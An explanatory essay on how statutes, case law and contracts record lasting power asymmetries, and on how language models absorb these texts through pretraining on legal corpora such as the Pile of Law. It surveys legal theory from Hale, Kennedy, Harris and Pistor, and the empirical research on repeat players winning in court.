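# Power imbalances in legal texts and the AI models trained on them

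## Legal texts and how models learn from them

Legal texts are the writings in which people make, apply and record law. The main kinds are statutes, court decisions and contracts. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of all three. These texts record power asymmetries, meaning lasting differences between groups or parties in their ability to make rules, use them or bargain under them. For most of legal history, for example, women could not vote for the legislatures whose statutes governed them, and a model trained on old statutes learns from what those legislatures wrote.

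### Statutes, case law and contracts

A statute is a written rule that a legislature enacts. It usually applies to everyone it describes from a set date, and it stays in force until the legislature amends or repeals it or a court strikes it down. Legislatures leave much of the detail to government agencies, whose regulations bind people in nearly the same way.

Case law is the body of opinions in which judges explain how they decided disputes. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, these opinions are a source of law because past decisions serve as precedents, which lawyers expect later courts to follow in similar cases. Lower courts must follow the courts above them, and a country's highest court normally follows its own earlier decisions. Only the holding, meaning the reasoning on which the result depended, is binding, so later courts need not follow a judge's asides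 or a dissent. Civil-law countries such as France and Germany rely more on codes and give a single past decision less formal weight.

A judge who dislikes a precedent can look for a factual difference that makes it inapplicable. A court of high enough rank can overrule it, declaring that courts should no longer follow it. The US Supreme Court accepted "separate but equal" facilities for Black and white people in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), then rejected that doctrine for public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). Constitutional amendments can also undo a decision, as the amendments that followed the American Civil War did to *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the Court had held that Black descendants of slaves could not be citizens. The old opinions remain unchanged in the law reports.

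A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. The parties set their own rules, such as for a loan, job or phone plan, and these generally bind only them. In common-law countries, each side must normally give something in exchange, called consideration. If one side breaks the agreement, the other can sue, usually for money. Courts will often enforce the wording even when only one side had any say in it.

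### How a model learns from text

Models calculate with numbers, so they first have to turn words into numbers. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word. Early methods started with random lists, moved through a large body of text a few words at a time, and adjusted each word's list to better predict the neighbouring words. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar lists. Researchers usually measure this similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. This is why "plaintiff" has a list similar to that of "defendant", and a group's name can become similar to "criminal" in the same way. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures associations like the one between a group's name and "criminal".

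These older methods give each word a single list of numbers. In a modern language model the list depends on the sentence, so "consideration" gets different numbers in a contract than in "consideration for the neighbours".

The bulk of a modern model's learning happens in pretraining. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, define this as training a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a mass of unstructured text. Suppose the text so far runs "the judgment of the lower court is". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then checks which token really came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave it:

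penalty = −log *p*

The penalty is about 0.7 when the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 when it gives it 0.01. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. If "affirmed" follows a given phrase more often than "reversed" does in the training text, the model's probabilities come to reflect that. A related family of models, including Google's BERT, learns by filling in hidden words instead.

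The training penalty for a wrong prediction is the same whether or not the text is good law. CourtListener, a free database of US court records, includes concurring and dissenting opinions alongside majority ones, as Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*. A model trains on a dissent in the same way as on a binding holding. It can still learn to distinguish them, but it has to learn a text's legal status from other texts. Many later documents describe *Brown*'s effect on *Plessy*, for example, and a model has to learn about that effect to predict them well. For an obscure decision, there may be very few such documents.

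Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further towards the behaviour they want. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual method. People and other AI systems evaluate the model's outputs against a written specification, typically the developer's own, and repeated training moves the model towards outputs that fit the specification better. This training still starts from whatever the model learned in pretraining.

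### Three routes from law into a model

Most models learn law from ordinary pretraining text. *Manacá-1B* (2026), an open Brazilian-Portuguese language model, is a strong example because about 4.8 billion of its 20.1 billion pretraining tokens (24%) come from a public-domain collection of Brazilian legal and legislative documents.

There is direct evidence that models absorb legal conventions this way. US courts sometimes let people sue under a name such as "Jane Doe", for example in harassment cases. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) took about 500 paragraphs from court opinions that used such a pseudonym and made 100 copies of each sentence with ordinary names in its place. They compared the probabilities two models assigned to each version. A BERT model that they had pretrained on legal text, without giving it any rule about when courts allow anonymity, favoured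 "Jane Doe" by about 3 points more than standard BERT did. It also slightly favoured "Jane Doe" in unrelated biographies, but the difference remained after they accounted for that.

Models can also be trained more deliberately on labelled data, where each example pairs a text with the answer the model should learn to give. In judgment prediction, the text is the facts of a case and the answer is what the court decided. Henderson and colleagues built a small task of this type from the published rulings of the Board of Immigration Appeals, a US body that reviews immigration decisions. Some rulings give the applicant's full name and others only initials. The researchers masked the words that referred to the applicant and trained a model to predict, paragraph by paragraph, whether the Board had used the full name or initials. The model scored about 80% on F1, a measure that accounts for both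 misses and false alarms.

The researchers next added single sentences to unrelated biographies. A sentence about seeking asylum or suffering torture made the model more likely to predict initials, and one about a criminal offence made it less likely, broadly in line with federal disclosure rules. This is reassuring only if the Board behaved well, because the "correct" answers in such a dataset are whatever officials did. If the Board had protected one nationality's privacy less than another's, a model that copied this disparity would have scored higher.

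Developers can combine these two routes. The additional pretraining text for *LegalMidm* (2026), a Korean legal model, included about 534 million tokens of statutes and court decisions. Its developers then trained it on separate task data, including summaries of precedents, drafts of complaints and multiple-choice questions on legal knowledge.

Law can also serve as a stated target for behaviour, an approach that Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment. Their examples include a system that makes no fraudulent claims when it markets a product, whether or not fraud law applies to the system. How often a rule appears in the training text matters less under this approach. Somebody has to choose which rules to use, and from which country, so other people can at least see the choice and argue with it. Pretraining also involves choices about law, but they tend to be by-products of decisions about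 copyright and file quality.

### The Pile of Law

A legal corpus is a large collection of legal texts that someone has gathered for analysis or for training models. The standard open example is the Pile of Law, which Henderson and colleagues released in 2022. It holds about 256 GB of English-language text from 35 sources, or roughly 30 billion words in 10 million documents. They wanted it both for pretraining legal models and for studying how courts and agencies keep private or offensive material out of public records. Adding up the sizes that they list for each source gives this make-up:

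| Type of text | Size | Share | Largest sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions, court filings and agency rulings | 171 GB | 67% | CourtListener opinions (79 GB), federal court filings (70 GB), veterans' benefit appeals (18 GB) |
| Contracts | 56 GB | 22% | Two collections of mainly commercial contracts, Atticus (42 GB) and EDGAR (14 GB) |
| Statutes, regulations, bills, constitutions and founding-era letters | 15 GB | 6% | US state codes (9 GB) |
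| Hearings, debates and oral arguments | 11 GB | 4% | US congressional hearings (8 GB) |
| Official reports, legal memos, study materials and online advice | 3 GB | 1% | Reports of US inspectors general (2.5 GB) |

Text from disputes takes up nearly twelve times as much space as legislation. The US Code, which collects the general and permanent federal statutes, takes up less than 0.4 GB, while the decisions of a single agency, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, take up almost fifty times as much. In each of those cases, a veteran asks for more benefits and the government argues for the status quo. Of the 56 GB of contracts, only about 0.1 GB consists of credit card agreements and online terms of service, the contracts that ordinary people are most likely to have entered.

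The size of a text is only a rough guide to its influence, since one short statute can govern many cases and later opinions will quote it repeatedly. Still, every token contributes to the loss in next-token training, and most of the tokens here come from litigation. Much of the litigation text is filings, in which lawyers argue for the clients who hired them.

The corpus is also mostly American. Henderson and colleagues attribute this to licensing. For example, the main online repository of British and Irish judgments forbids users to store copies of them. Other gaps have more to do with who goes to court and what gets published.

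### How much law general models read

Legal text makes up a small part of the Common Pile, a recent open dataset that Kandpal and colleagues assembled from 30 sources for pretraining general models. The core of its legal text is a set of 6.7 million US court cases. In the raw collection, which is dominated by computer code, case law is 78 of 7,558 GB, or 1%. Cleaning removed most of the code and raised case law's share to about 4%. Kandpal and colleagues then repeated the sources they judged most useful up to six times but used the case law only once, which reduced it to 1.9% of the mixture that trained their two Comma models. Regulatory documents, federal government publications and British parliamentary debates make up another 2.4%.

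Two per cent is still 19.4 billion tokens, nearly as much text as the whole pretraining corpus of *Manacá-1B*. But Kandpal and colleagues left the case law out of the last phase of training, which used only the sources they rated highest. It's hard to say how much that weakens the case law's influence.

Models trained mainly on web pages get a different mix. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to sort a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and, separately, by format. The topic "Crime & Law" made up 3.1% of the corpus. It includes law enforcement, so it probably contains a good deal of crime reporting as well as legal text, while the legislative process falls under politics. The format "Legal Notices", which includes documents such as terms of service, privacy policies and licence agreements, made up 0.6%. The two categories overlap,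 so their shares can't be added.

Filtering changes these shares again, because developers often keep only the pages that an automatic quality score ranks highest. When Wettig and colleagues applied two widely used scores, legal notices fell to 0.2% of the text under one and 0.1% under the other, while "Crime & Law" stayed between 2.2% and 3.3%. A general model's training data may therefore contain far more writing about crime and courts than actual consumer contracts. The makers of the leading commercial models rarely publish such breakdowns, so estimates for those models have to rely on open datasets.

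Developers also cannot rely on a filter to separate outdated law from current law. Henderson and colleagues ran four automatic toxicity filters, which give scores from 0 to 1, on sentences from US Supreme Court opinions. The sentence from *Dred Scott* that denies citizenship to the descendants of slaves scored between 0.26 and 0.54. A sentence from *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) scored between 0.52 and 0.94 because it quoted the ban on interracial marriage that the Court was striking down. A developer who discarded high-scoring documents could easily lose *Loving* and keep *Dred Scott*.

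So general models learn from millions of judgments without anyone setting out to teach them law. The people who wrote the rules, argued the cases and drafted the contracts often had far more power than the people those texts bound. What does a model learn from such texts besides the rules themselves?

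## What it means for law to encode power

Almost every legal rule helps some people at the expense of others. A speed limit protects pedestrians and costs drivers time, but it would be odd to call it an encoding of pedestrians' power over drivers. The idea has to be narrower to be useful. A power asymmetry in law is entrenched when three conditions hold:

1. A rule gives one side an advantage over another.
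2. The advantage traces, at least in part, to unequal power over making the rule.
3. The losing side cannot readily change the rule by ordinary means such as voting, lobbying, suing or bargaining.

The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 meets all three. The officials who heard cases under it earned ten dollars for sending a person into slavery and five for releasing them, and the accused could not testify. Enslaved people could not vote for the Congress that passed the Act, but the Constitution counted each of them as three-fifths of a person when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slaveholding states extra seats.

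Readers can often see an advantage in the text of a rule. The other two conditions depend on who sat in the legislature or on the bench, who could afford to lobby or sue, and who can vote now. These facts can change while the text stays the same. For example, when women won the vote, it became easier for them to change statutes they had played no part in making. So nobody can establish entrenchment from a rule's text alone, and a model can learn about it only if other documents describe the history.

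### Stereotypes, broken rules and justified differences

A legal text can express a stereotype, a belief about a group, without giving it legal effect. In *Bradwell v. Illinois* (1873), the US Supreme Court let Illinois keep Myra Bradwell out of the legal profession because she was a woman. One justice wrote in a separate opinion that women's "natural and proper timidity and delicacy" made them unfit for many occupations. The main opinion relied instead on the ground that practicing law was not a privilege of US citizenship. Deleting the remark about timidity would leave a text that still records a rule excluding women.

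Discrimination in applying a fair rule is a separate problem. A clerk who turns away qualified applicants from one ethnic group is breaking the rule, and the remedy is to enforce it.

Some differences in treatment also have good reasons behind them. Adults decided that children cannot vote, and children cannot change this, but they gain the vote when they grow up, so the rule creates no lasting difference between groups. Medical licensing is harder to classify. A rule that only licensed surgeons may operate gives surgeons an advantage, and their associations have often lobbied for such rules. The main defence of the rule is that it protects patients, and people can check that claim against evidence. A rule that meets the three conditions isn't necessarily unjust, but its age and legal status are poor evidence in its favour.

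### Three forms

In an open hierarchy, the rule names the groups and ranks them. *Whiteness as Property* (Cheryl Harris, 1993) describes the American slave codes that began to appear around 1680. They forbade Black people to own property, carry weapons, meet in public or travel without a permit. A Virginia law of 1662 gave the child of an Englishman and a Black woman the mother's status, slave or free. This reversed the usual common-law rule that status came from the father, and so let slaveholders profit from the children they fathered. Open hierarchy is the easiest form to find in a legal corpus because the text states the ranking explicitly.

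Other rules are neutrally worded but apply to people in unequal positions. The traditional rule that land belongs to its first possessor doesn't mention race, but Harris shows that American lawmakers and judges counted enclosing and tilling land as possession and discounted hunting on it or holding it in common. A Native American nation could therefore live on land for centuries without legally possessing it. The US Supreme Court was more candid in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), when it held that tribes could convey title only to the government, and that conquest gives a title which the conqueror's courts "cannot deny".

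In the third form, a rule gives officials discretion and they use it unevenly. Southern US states once made voters pass literacy tests, and local registrars could choose the questions and judge the answers. A registrar who gave Black applicants harder questions was using a power the state had granted, unlike the clerk who ignores the rules. People who failed could not vote for legislators who might have abolished the test. A researcher who read only the statute would find a literacy requirement that seemed reasonable.

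In *The Stakes of Law, or Hale and Foucault!* (1991), Harvard legal theorist Duncan Kennedy sorts American race law along similar lines. He observes that reformers first noticed the openly unequal rules and their unequal enforcement, and only later saw that the background rules of private business mattered too.

### Property as a source of coercive power

The classic argument about background rules comes from Robert Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*. Hale, who taught at Columbia University, was reviewing a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another and otherwise, with some exceptions, to leave the economy alone. Hale replied that protecting property is itself a form of compulsion:

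1. To protect property, the government forces everyone but the owner to leave the thing alone, even if they would use it peacefully.
2. The owner can lift this duty for anyone and can set a price for doing so.
3. People need food, and in a settled country somebody already owns the food, the land for growing it and the equipment for making other goods to sell.
4. A person without property must therefore accept some owner's terms or starve, and property law is what blocks the other ways out.
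5. Owners need workers and customers, who can push back by withholding their labour or their cash.
6. So each person's income depends on how much pressure they can put on others and how much they can resist, and the law hands out a large part of that power.

One of Hale's examples is a bag of peanuts. The buyer pays five cents for legal permission to eat it. The seller can't charge much more, because the buyer would go without or find another seller. A job works the same way, except that going without wages is far worse than going without peanuts. Hale answered the objection that customers are free not to buy by noting that people can also avoid a tobacco tax by not smoking, and that nobody concludes the tax is voluntary.

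He used "coercion" as a morally neutral word. If it meant only pressure that the law forbids, every legal system would forbid private coercion by definition, and there would be nothing to investigate. On his account, a worker who wins higher wages by threatening to quit is coercing the employer too.

This breadth makes the argument hard to reject, but it also limits its usefulness. If wages, profits and peanuts all involve coercion, calling something coercive doesn't help a reformer decide what to change. The libertarian essay *Are Markets Coercive?* criticises both progressive legal scholars and "post-liberal" conservatives for taking the argument as an indictment of capitalism. Hale wrote that handing a factory to public officials or a union would just transfer the constraining power to different people. He also accepted that some inequality is useful because it encourages production.

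His argument establishes that no distribution of income exists before the law that the law could then leave alone or disturb. It gives much less support for the other two conditions. None of the six steps shows that owners wrote property law for their own benefit, or that people without property cannot change it.

### Permissions and feedback

Kennedy turns the argument into a method, which is to change one background rule of a bargain between two groups, hold everything else constant and ask who gains. If employers lost their right to spend money telling workers why they oppose a union, bargaining power would probably shift slightly towards workers. Changing dozens of rules in the same direction could produce a large shift. The relevant rules cover what the sides may do to each other, such as striking or hiring replacements, and what they could do instead of making a deal. Taxi licensing,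 for example, can weaken factory workers by closing off one alternative to a factory job.

He also borrows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's point that a permission is as much a legal rule as a prohibition. In most American jurisdictions, a landowner may put up a building that blocks the neighbours' light. Lawmakers could have given the neighbours a claim and chose not to, so this isn't a gap in the law. Before governments regulated workplace safety, the employer's permission to run a dangerous factory affected workers' welfare just as the later prohibitions did. Permissions can be hard to find in legal corpora because a permission may have no statute behind it and may appear only in old opinions where somebody challenged it and lost.

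Kennedy explains better than Hale how an advantage becomes entrenched. A group that gains economically can spend the gains on lawsuits and legislation, which may bring it further gains. But he notes that the process can also reverse, for instance when successful boycotts turn the public against unions. Some effects are very hard to predict. Easier divorce might strengthen women's position at work by making marriage a more attractive alternative to a job, or weaken it by making marriage less secure. Other rule changes have little effect on distribution. Background rules are therefore worth examining, but it would be a mistake to assume their effects in advance.

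Kennedy's account of the 1981 US air traffic controllers' strike shows both the appeal of his method and its weakness. President Reagan dismissed the strikers, and people usually explain his victory by his popularity or the union's mistakes. Kennedy points out that federal employees had no right to strike, that some union officials and members went to jail, and that the government was free to hire substitutes. He argues that the union might have won if the law had forbidden substitutes, which is plausible but can't be tested.

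### Race and assets as legal advantages

Hale wrote about owners and non-owners without asking how race affected who became an owner. Harris starts from slavery and the seizure of Native American land, where the law used race to determine who could be enslaved and whose possession of land it recognized. Being white therefore brought legal entitlements, and courts decided who qualified. In *Sunseri v. Cassagne*, a Louisiana case from around 1940, a man sought to annul his marriage on the ground that his wife had a Black great-great-grandmother. She had attended white schools and was registered to vote as white. The court still ruled that she was not white, because official records described her and some of her relatives as "colored", and it found sufficient grounds for an annulment. Courts also let white people sue for defamation when someone called them Black, a rule one court reaffirmed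 as late as 1957, but Black people could not sue for being called white.

Harris argues from such cases that whiteness functioned as a kind of property. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined property as an established expectation of benefiting from something, and many theorists treat the right to exclude others as its core. Harris answers the objection that nobody can sell their whiteness by pointing out that nobody can sell a medical degree either, yet some courts have treated one as property to divide in a divorce.

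Finally, she argues that after legal segregation ended, courts went on protecting the expectations it had created, because they took the existing distribution as a neutral baseline. This is harder to prove than her earlier steps, which rest on statutes and judgments that anyone can read. It requires separating what people owe to past privilege from what they owe to other things, and often that can't be done cleanly. For example, a white worker at a factory that used to hire only white people earned seniority through years of work, but Black workers had no chance to earn it. Still, her argument is a convincing account of how an advantage can outlast the rule that produced it.

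Katharina Pistor makes a related argument about wealth. Pistor (2019), in *The Code of Capital*, argues that an asset such as land, a loan or an idea becomes capital when lawyers give it certain legal attributes:

- **Priority:** the holder's claim ranks ahead of weaker claims.
- **Durability:** the claim lasts, because the law shields the asset from some creditors.
- **Universality:** the claim holds against everyone, including people who never agreed to it.
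- **Convertibility:** the holder can exchange the asset for state money when private buyers disappear.

Lawyers build these attributes mainly from contract, property, collateral, trust, corporate and bankruptcy law. Suppose a company fails with a building worth £80,000 and other assets worth £20,000. It owes a bank £80,000 and its suppliers £60,000. If all the creditors ranked equally, each would recover about 71% of its claim. If the bank holds a mortgage on the building, it recovers everything and the suppliers get 33%, because the mortgage binds them even if they have never seen it.

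In Pistor's account, asset holders can have power over making a rule without controlling a legislature. They can hire lawyers who combine existing legal tools in new ways, usually under English or New York law, and then rely on states to enforce the result. Most of this work happens in law firms, and many of the arrangements never come before a court.

It is less clear how much inequality this explains. Pistor reports that the richest 1% of people captured 27% of the growth in global wealth between 1980 and 2017, while the poorer half of the world captured 12%. She accepts that other explanations, such as globalisation, are at least partly plausible. *The Political Economy of Private Law*, a scholarly response, identifies an ambiguity in her phrase "wealth creation", which can mean producing new wealth or keeping assets over time. The difference matters for the suppliers in the example because,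 if the bank would not have lent without a mortgage, there might have been no company to buy their goods. The argument best explains who keeps wealth when things go wrong.

### Hard cases

Employment at will is the default rule in nearly every US state. Either side can end the job at any time, for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. The rule is worded the same for both sides, but the worker usually has more to lose than the firm. American courts spread the rule in the late nineteenth century, mostly without a vote in any legislature, and Montana's legislature replaced it in 1987. Some workers can change the default more readily than others. Unions often bargain for contracts that allow dismissal only for good cause. A warehouse worker in a one-employer town has a strong case for calling the rule entrenched, while a specialist with three job offers does not.

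Some bankruptcy rules restrain creditors, and others protect certain creditors. A discharge cancels debts that a person cannot pay, overriding promises that creditors could otherwise enforce. The same body of law puts mortgage holders ahead of unsecured suppliers. Even this ranking doesn't always favour the strong, because before bankruptcy law existed, as Pistor notes, the first creditor to reach the debtor was likely to take everything. It therefore makes more sense to classify each rule separately than to classify bankruptcy law as a whole. For example, the US rule that makes student loans much harder to cancel than credit card debt is a better candidate for an entrenched advantage than the discharge is.

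Collective bargaining statutes restrain employers more directly. The US National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave most private-sector workers the right to organise and obliged employers to bargain with their unions. It left out farm and domestic workers, who made up a large share of the Black workforce in the South. Later legislation and court rulings shifted power in both directions. Congress banned secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one firm to stop dealing with another, and judges ruled that union organisers could sometimes enter an employer's premises against the employer's will.

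Civil rights acts are the clearest case of law taking an advantage away. Until the 1960s, business owners in many states could turn away Black customers and job applicants, and many people saw this as part of everyone's freedom to choose whom to deal with. In Kennedy's terms, the legislation withdrew that permission. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 while many Black southerners still could not vote, just as some legislatures had passed married women's property laws before women could vote. People without formal power can sometimes win such changes, though these took decades of organising. Kennedy warns that technical changes to the burden of proof or the measure of damages can later make a civil rights law far less effective.

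### What the defenders of law deny

The English historian E. P. Thompson thought that this restraining side of law deserved more respect than his fellow radicals gave it. His book *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) studies the Black Act of 1723, which imposed the death penalty for dozens of offences, including some kinds of deer poaching in disguise. Thompson had no doubt that the Act served the men who passed it, but he still ended the book by calling the rule of law "an unqualified human good". He argued that rulers who claim to govern by law have to follow it some of the time, because courts that always found for the powerful would persuade nobody. This gives weaker people a way to use the law against their rulers.

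Many on the left treated Thompson as a traitor for this. Daniel Cole (2001), in *An Unqualified Human Good*, argues that they misread him. Thompson was distinguishing rulers who are constrained by legal rules from rulers who can do as they like regardless. He therefore accepted that law gives some people an advantage and that the powerful write much of it, but he denied that it is only their instrument and that the losing side has no legal means of resistance. This is a good answer to the crude theory that law does whatever the ruling class wants, but Hale did not hold that theory, because he thought workers and customers had real power of their own.

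The historical evidence for the restraint is also ambiguous. A review of Thompson's book in The New York Review of Books describes the occasional execution of a member of the ruling class as "shrewd tokenism" that kept the public's sense of justice on the side of the law. Following rules also restrains people very little when the rules authorise the harm. Harris quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's bitter remark that the United States had managed to destroy Native Americans and strip them of their rights "legally".

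Defenders of democracy reply instead that enacted law carries the consent of the people it governs. Kolt and colleagues rely on a version of this argument when they attribute the advantages of legal alignment mainly to law's public legitimacy. They write that legal rules in a democracy ideally come from transparent and accountable processes. On this view, if everyone has a vote, the advantage a rule gives the winning side doesn't come from unequal power to make the rule, and the losing side can try to change it at the next election.

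This argument works well for recent statutes passed under universal suffrage, but badly for laws made before most people could vote and for the large parts of property and contract law that judges made. Hale called representative government "a crude (a very crude) device" for settling economic conflicts and added that people in other countries have no vote on decisions that may affect them badly. A democrat could use Kennedy's point about permissions to answer that if inaction is a policy, a legislature that leaves an old rule in place has chosen it. That's fair, but silence is weak evidence of consent when repeal takes money and organisation that the losing side may lack. Whether consent of this kind gives an AI system reason to obey an unjust law is a separate question.

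In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek defended judge-made law. He argued that common-law judges mostly put into words the rules that people already follow, then adjust them case by case, and that the resulting law contains knowledge from many generations that no legislature could gather. On this view, nobody designed the common law, so its advantages don't come from anyone's power over how it was made. Richard Epstein, an American legal scholar, similarly holds that property rights grow out of a community's customs and that the state's main job is to discover and enforce them.

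Harris answers that settlers replaced Native American customs by force and then called their own customs law. Pistor adds that private enforcement works best among people with similar assets and interests. When assets are very unequal, people with weaker claims have little reason to cooperate unless a state compels them.

Hayek conceded much of this. He wrote that one side's views had largely shaped the law between masters and servants, landlords and tenants, and creditors and debtors, especially where that side also supplied the judges. He thought legislation should correct such rules. His theory fits best where people regularly switch roles, like merchants who buy one week and sell the next and so want rules that are fair to both buyers and sellers. Landlords and tenants rarely switch roles, and neither do insurers and claimants.

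## How stronger parties shape the legal record

An insurer may defend thousands of similar claims a year, while most of the people who bring those claims never go to court again. This difference influences which rules courts and legislatures make and which disputes leave behind a document that anyone can collect, and both affect the text a model is trained on.

### Repeat players and one-shotters

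The standard account is *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the American law professor Marc Galanter. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, call it perhaps the most influential article in the study of law and society. Galanter called a party that faces many similar cases a repeat player, and one that rarely goes to court a one-shotter. Insurers, prosecutors and tax agencies are repeat players, while a divorcing spouse or someone hurt in a car accident is usually a one-shotter. A pure repeat player also has little at stake in any one case and enough money to plan for the long run. A one-shotter's claim tends to be either so large that losing would be a disaster or so small that it isn't worth a lawyer's fee.

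Repeat players know what kind of dispute is coming and can keep records for it, already employ specialists, and get to know the officials. In one small claims court that Galanter describes, the clerk spread out the cases so that one or two heavy users appeared each day, and he seemed more receptive to the creditors he knew than to debtors he had never met. An insurer that contests a thousand claims can also risk losing some of them to do better overall, while an injured person has only one claim.

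The most important advantage for the legal record is that repeat players can "play for rules". A decided case resolves a dispute and may also set a precedent. Parents fighting over custody of their only child have no reason to care about the precedent, but a repeat player does, so it will sometimes give up money now for a better rule later. It can settle the cases that might produce a bad precedent and pursue the promising ones to a ruling. Galanter therefore expected precedents to favour repeat players.

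Stewart Macaulay studied American car manufacturers and their dealers, who could sue under a federal statute if a manufacturer failed to act in good faith. The dealers who sued mostly wanted money, but the manufacturers wanted to know how their field staff could behave in future. The manufacturers could therefore justify spending $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000. They could settle when the facts favoured the dealer and fight when they did not. According to Macaulay, the result was a run of cases that favoured the manufacturers, even though the statute gave new rights only to dealers.

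Galanter presented all this as conjecture. He pointed out that only a small fraction of litigation involves disagreement about what the rule is, and that legal tradition, outside ideas and judges' preferences also shape the law. Repeat players aren't always powerful. Someone repeatedly arrested for drunkenness goes to court often but gains almost nothing from the experience. Organisations don't always pursue their long-run interests, either. Insurance staff, for example, sometimes let a large claim go to trial because approving a large settlement could damage their careers.

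### The economics of choosing which cases to fight

Suppose an insurer is defending a claim worth $1,000 and expects 500 more like it, all of which turn on the same unsettled point of law. A favourable precedent would raise its chance of winning each later case by 10 percentage points. To the insurer, the precedent is worth

500 × 0.10 × $1,000 = $50,000

This figure doesn't account for delay. If the later cases arrive evenly over ten years and the interest rate is 5%, it falls to about $39,000. The precedent is worth nothing to the claimant, who won't bring another case. The 500 later claimants would together lose as much as the insurer gains, but they aren't parties to the case, and most don't yet know they will have a claim.

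Assume that an unfavourable precedent would cost the insurer the same $50,000. In a case where the facts favour the claimant, the insurer might have a 20% chance of winning on appeal. The expected effect of an appeal on its later cases is then

0.2 × $50,000 − 0.8 × $50,000 = −$30,000

When the facts favour the claimant, paying the full $1,000, or even $5,000, is much cheaper for the insurer than risking an appeal loss that would affect later cases, and the claimant has good reason to accept. When the facts favour the insurer, the chances are reversed and an appeal is worth $30,000 to it in later cases, so it makes sense for the insurer to spend $10,000 on lawyers to contest a $1,000 claim.

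Suppose there are 100 such disputes, half with facts that favour the insurer and half with facts that favour the claimant. If appeal courts decided all of them, the insurer would win about 50. If the insurer settles the 50 that favour the claimant, the courts decide only the other 50, and the insurer wins about 40 of them. Someone who read the opinions would see the insurer winning 80% of the time on a question where the two sides were evenly matched. This can happen without any judge being biased or any claimant making a mistake.

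Economists built models of selective litigation in the 1970s for a different purpose. Richard Posner, a legal scholar who later became a judge, had argued that the common law is mostly efficient, meaning that its rules tend to maximise the total wealth of the people they affect, however that wealth is shared. The economists wanted to explain how this could happen even if judges weren't trying to achieve it. Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, restates his own model from 1977. Most disputes settle because a trial costs both sides money. But if a wasteful rule costs one side more over its future cases than the other side gains, the losing side has a reason to keep challenging it. The results depend on who expects to be back in court:

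- **Both sides**, such as two insurers arguing over a crash: wasteful rules attract challenges and tend to disappear.
- **Neither side:** nobody has a reason to challenge the rule, so it stays as it is.
- **One side only:** precedents come to favour that side, whether or not the resulting rule is efficient.

Disputes between insurers and claimants belong in the last group. George Priest's model, also from 1977, doesn't assume that anyone cares about the future. In his model, wasteful rules raise the stakes in disputes, so people litigate more often and courts have more chances to replace those rules. In Robert Cooter and Lewis Kornhauser's 1980 model, the law tends only somewhat towards efficiency, and good and bad rules coexist at any given time.

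In a later survey, *Judge Made Law*, Rubin (1998) concedes that these models failed to explain why the common law would be efficient. One problem, which William Landes and Posner identified, is that an unsuccessful challenge can strengthen the precedent it was meant to overturn. Jack Hirshleifer generalised Rubin's one-sided case and showed that the law could come to favour whichever side organises most easily. Gillian Hadfield argued that judges see only a biased sample of disputes, so they couldn't reliably improve the law even if they wanted to. This is a serious difficulty for Hayek's view that case-by-case adjustment builds up the knowledge of generations, because judges can learn only from disputes that people bring to them.

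However, one-shotters can gain a repeat player of their own. Rubin and Martin Bailey argued that lawyers who handle many similar claims for injured people gave modern American accident law its shape. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, spent years choosing cases for the precedents they might set before it won *Brown*. The models therefore predict an advantage for organised litigants, who are often but not always rich.

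### Who wins in court

It's hard to score thousands of precedents by whom they help, so most researchers have counted wins instead. For *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (1987), Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues sampled 5,904 decisions by 16 state supreme courts, taking 18 cases per court from every fifth year between 1870 and 1970. Law students recorded who the parties were and who won. Opinions rarely mention the parties' wealth, so the researchers assumed that governments are usually stronger than businesses of similar size, and businesses stronger than individuals.

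They also had to deal with the fact that these courts upheld the lower court's decision about 60% of the time. A party that mostly defends decisions it has already won will look successful for that reason alone. Their solution was a measure called net advantage:

net advantage = party's success rate when it appeals − opponents' success rate when they appeal against it

State and large-city governments won 48.2% of their own appeals and lost 36.4% of the appeals that others brought against them, for a net advantage of 11.8 points. Business organisations had a net advantage of 3.1 points, while individuals had a disadvantage of 1.5 points. Small business owners did worse than individuals, with a disadvantage of 5.4 points. Wheeler and colleagues concluded that stronger parties had an advantage, but that it was generally small.

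Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan (1992) found a much larger gap in the federal courts of appeals. In published and unpublished decisions from three of the twelve regional circuits in 1986, the federal government had a net advantage of 45.1 points, businesses 1.6 and individuals −18.2. Because one year and three circuits is a narrow base, Songer, Sheehan and Haire's *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999) extended the analysis to a sample of published decisions from every circuit between 1925 and 1988, and found a smaller but still large government advantage.

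Part of this advantage comes from criminal appeals, which convicted people often bring even when they have little chance of winning. But the federal government also had a 26.7-point advantage over individuals in civil cases. A litigant's strength still predicted success after the researchers accounted for criminal cases and for the party of the presidents who appointed the judges.

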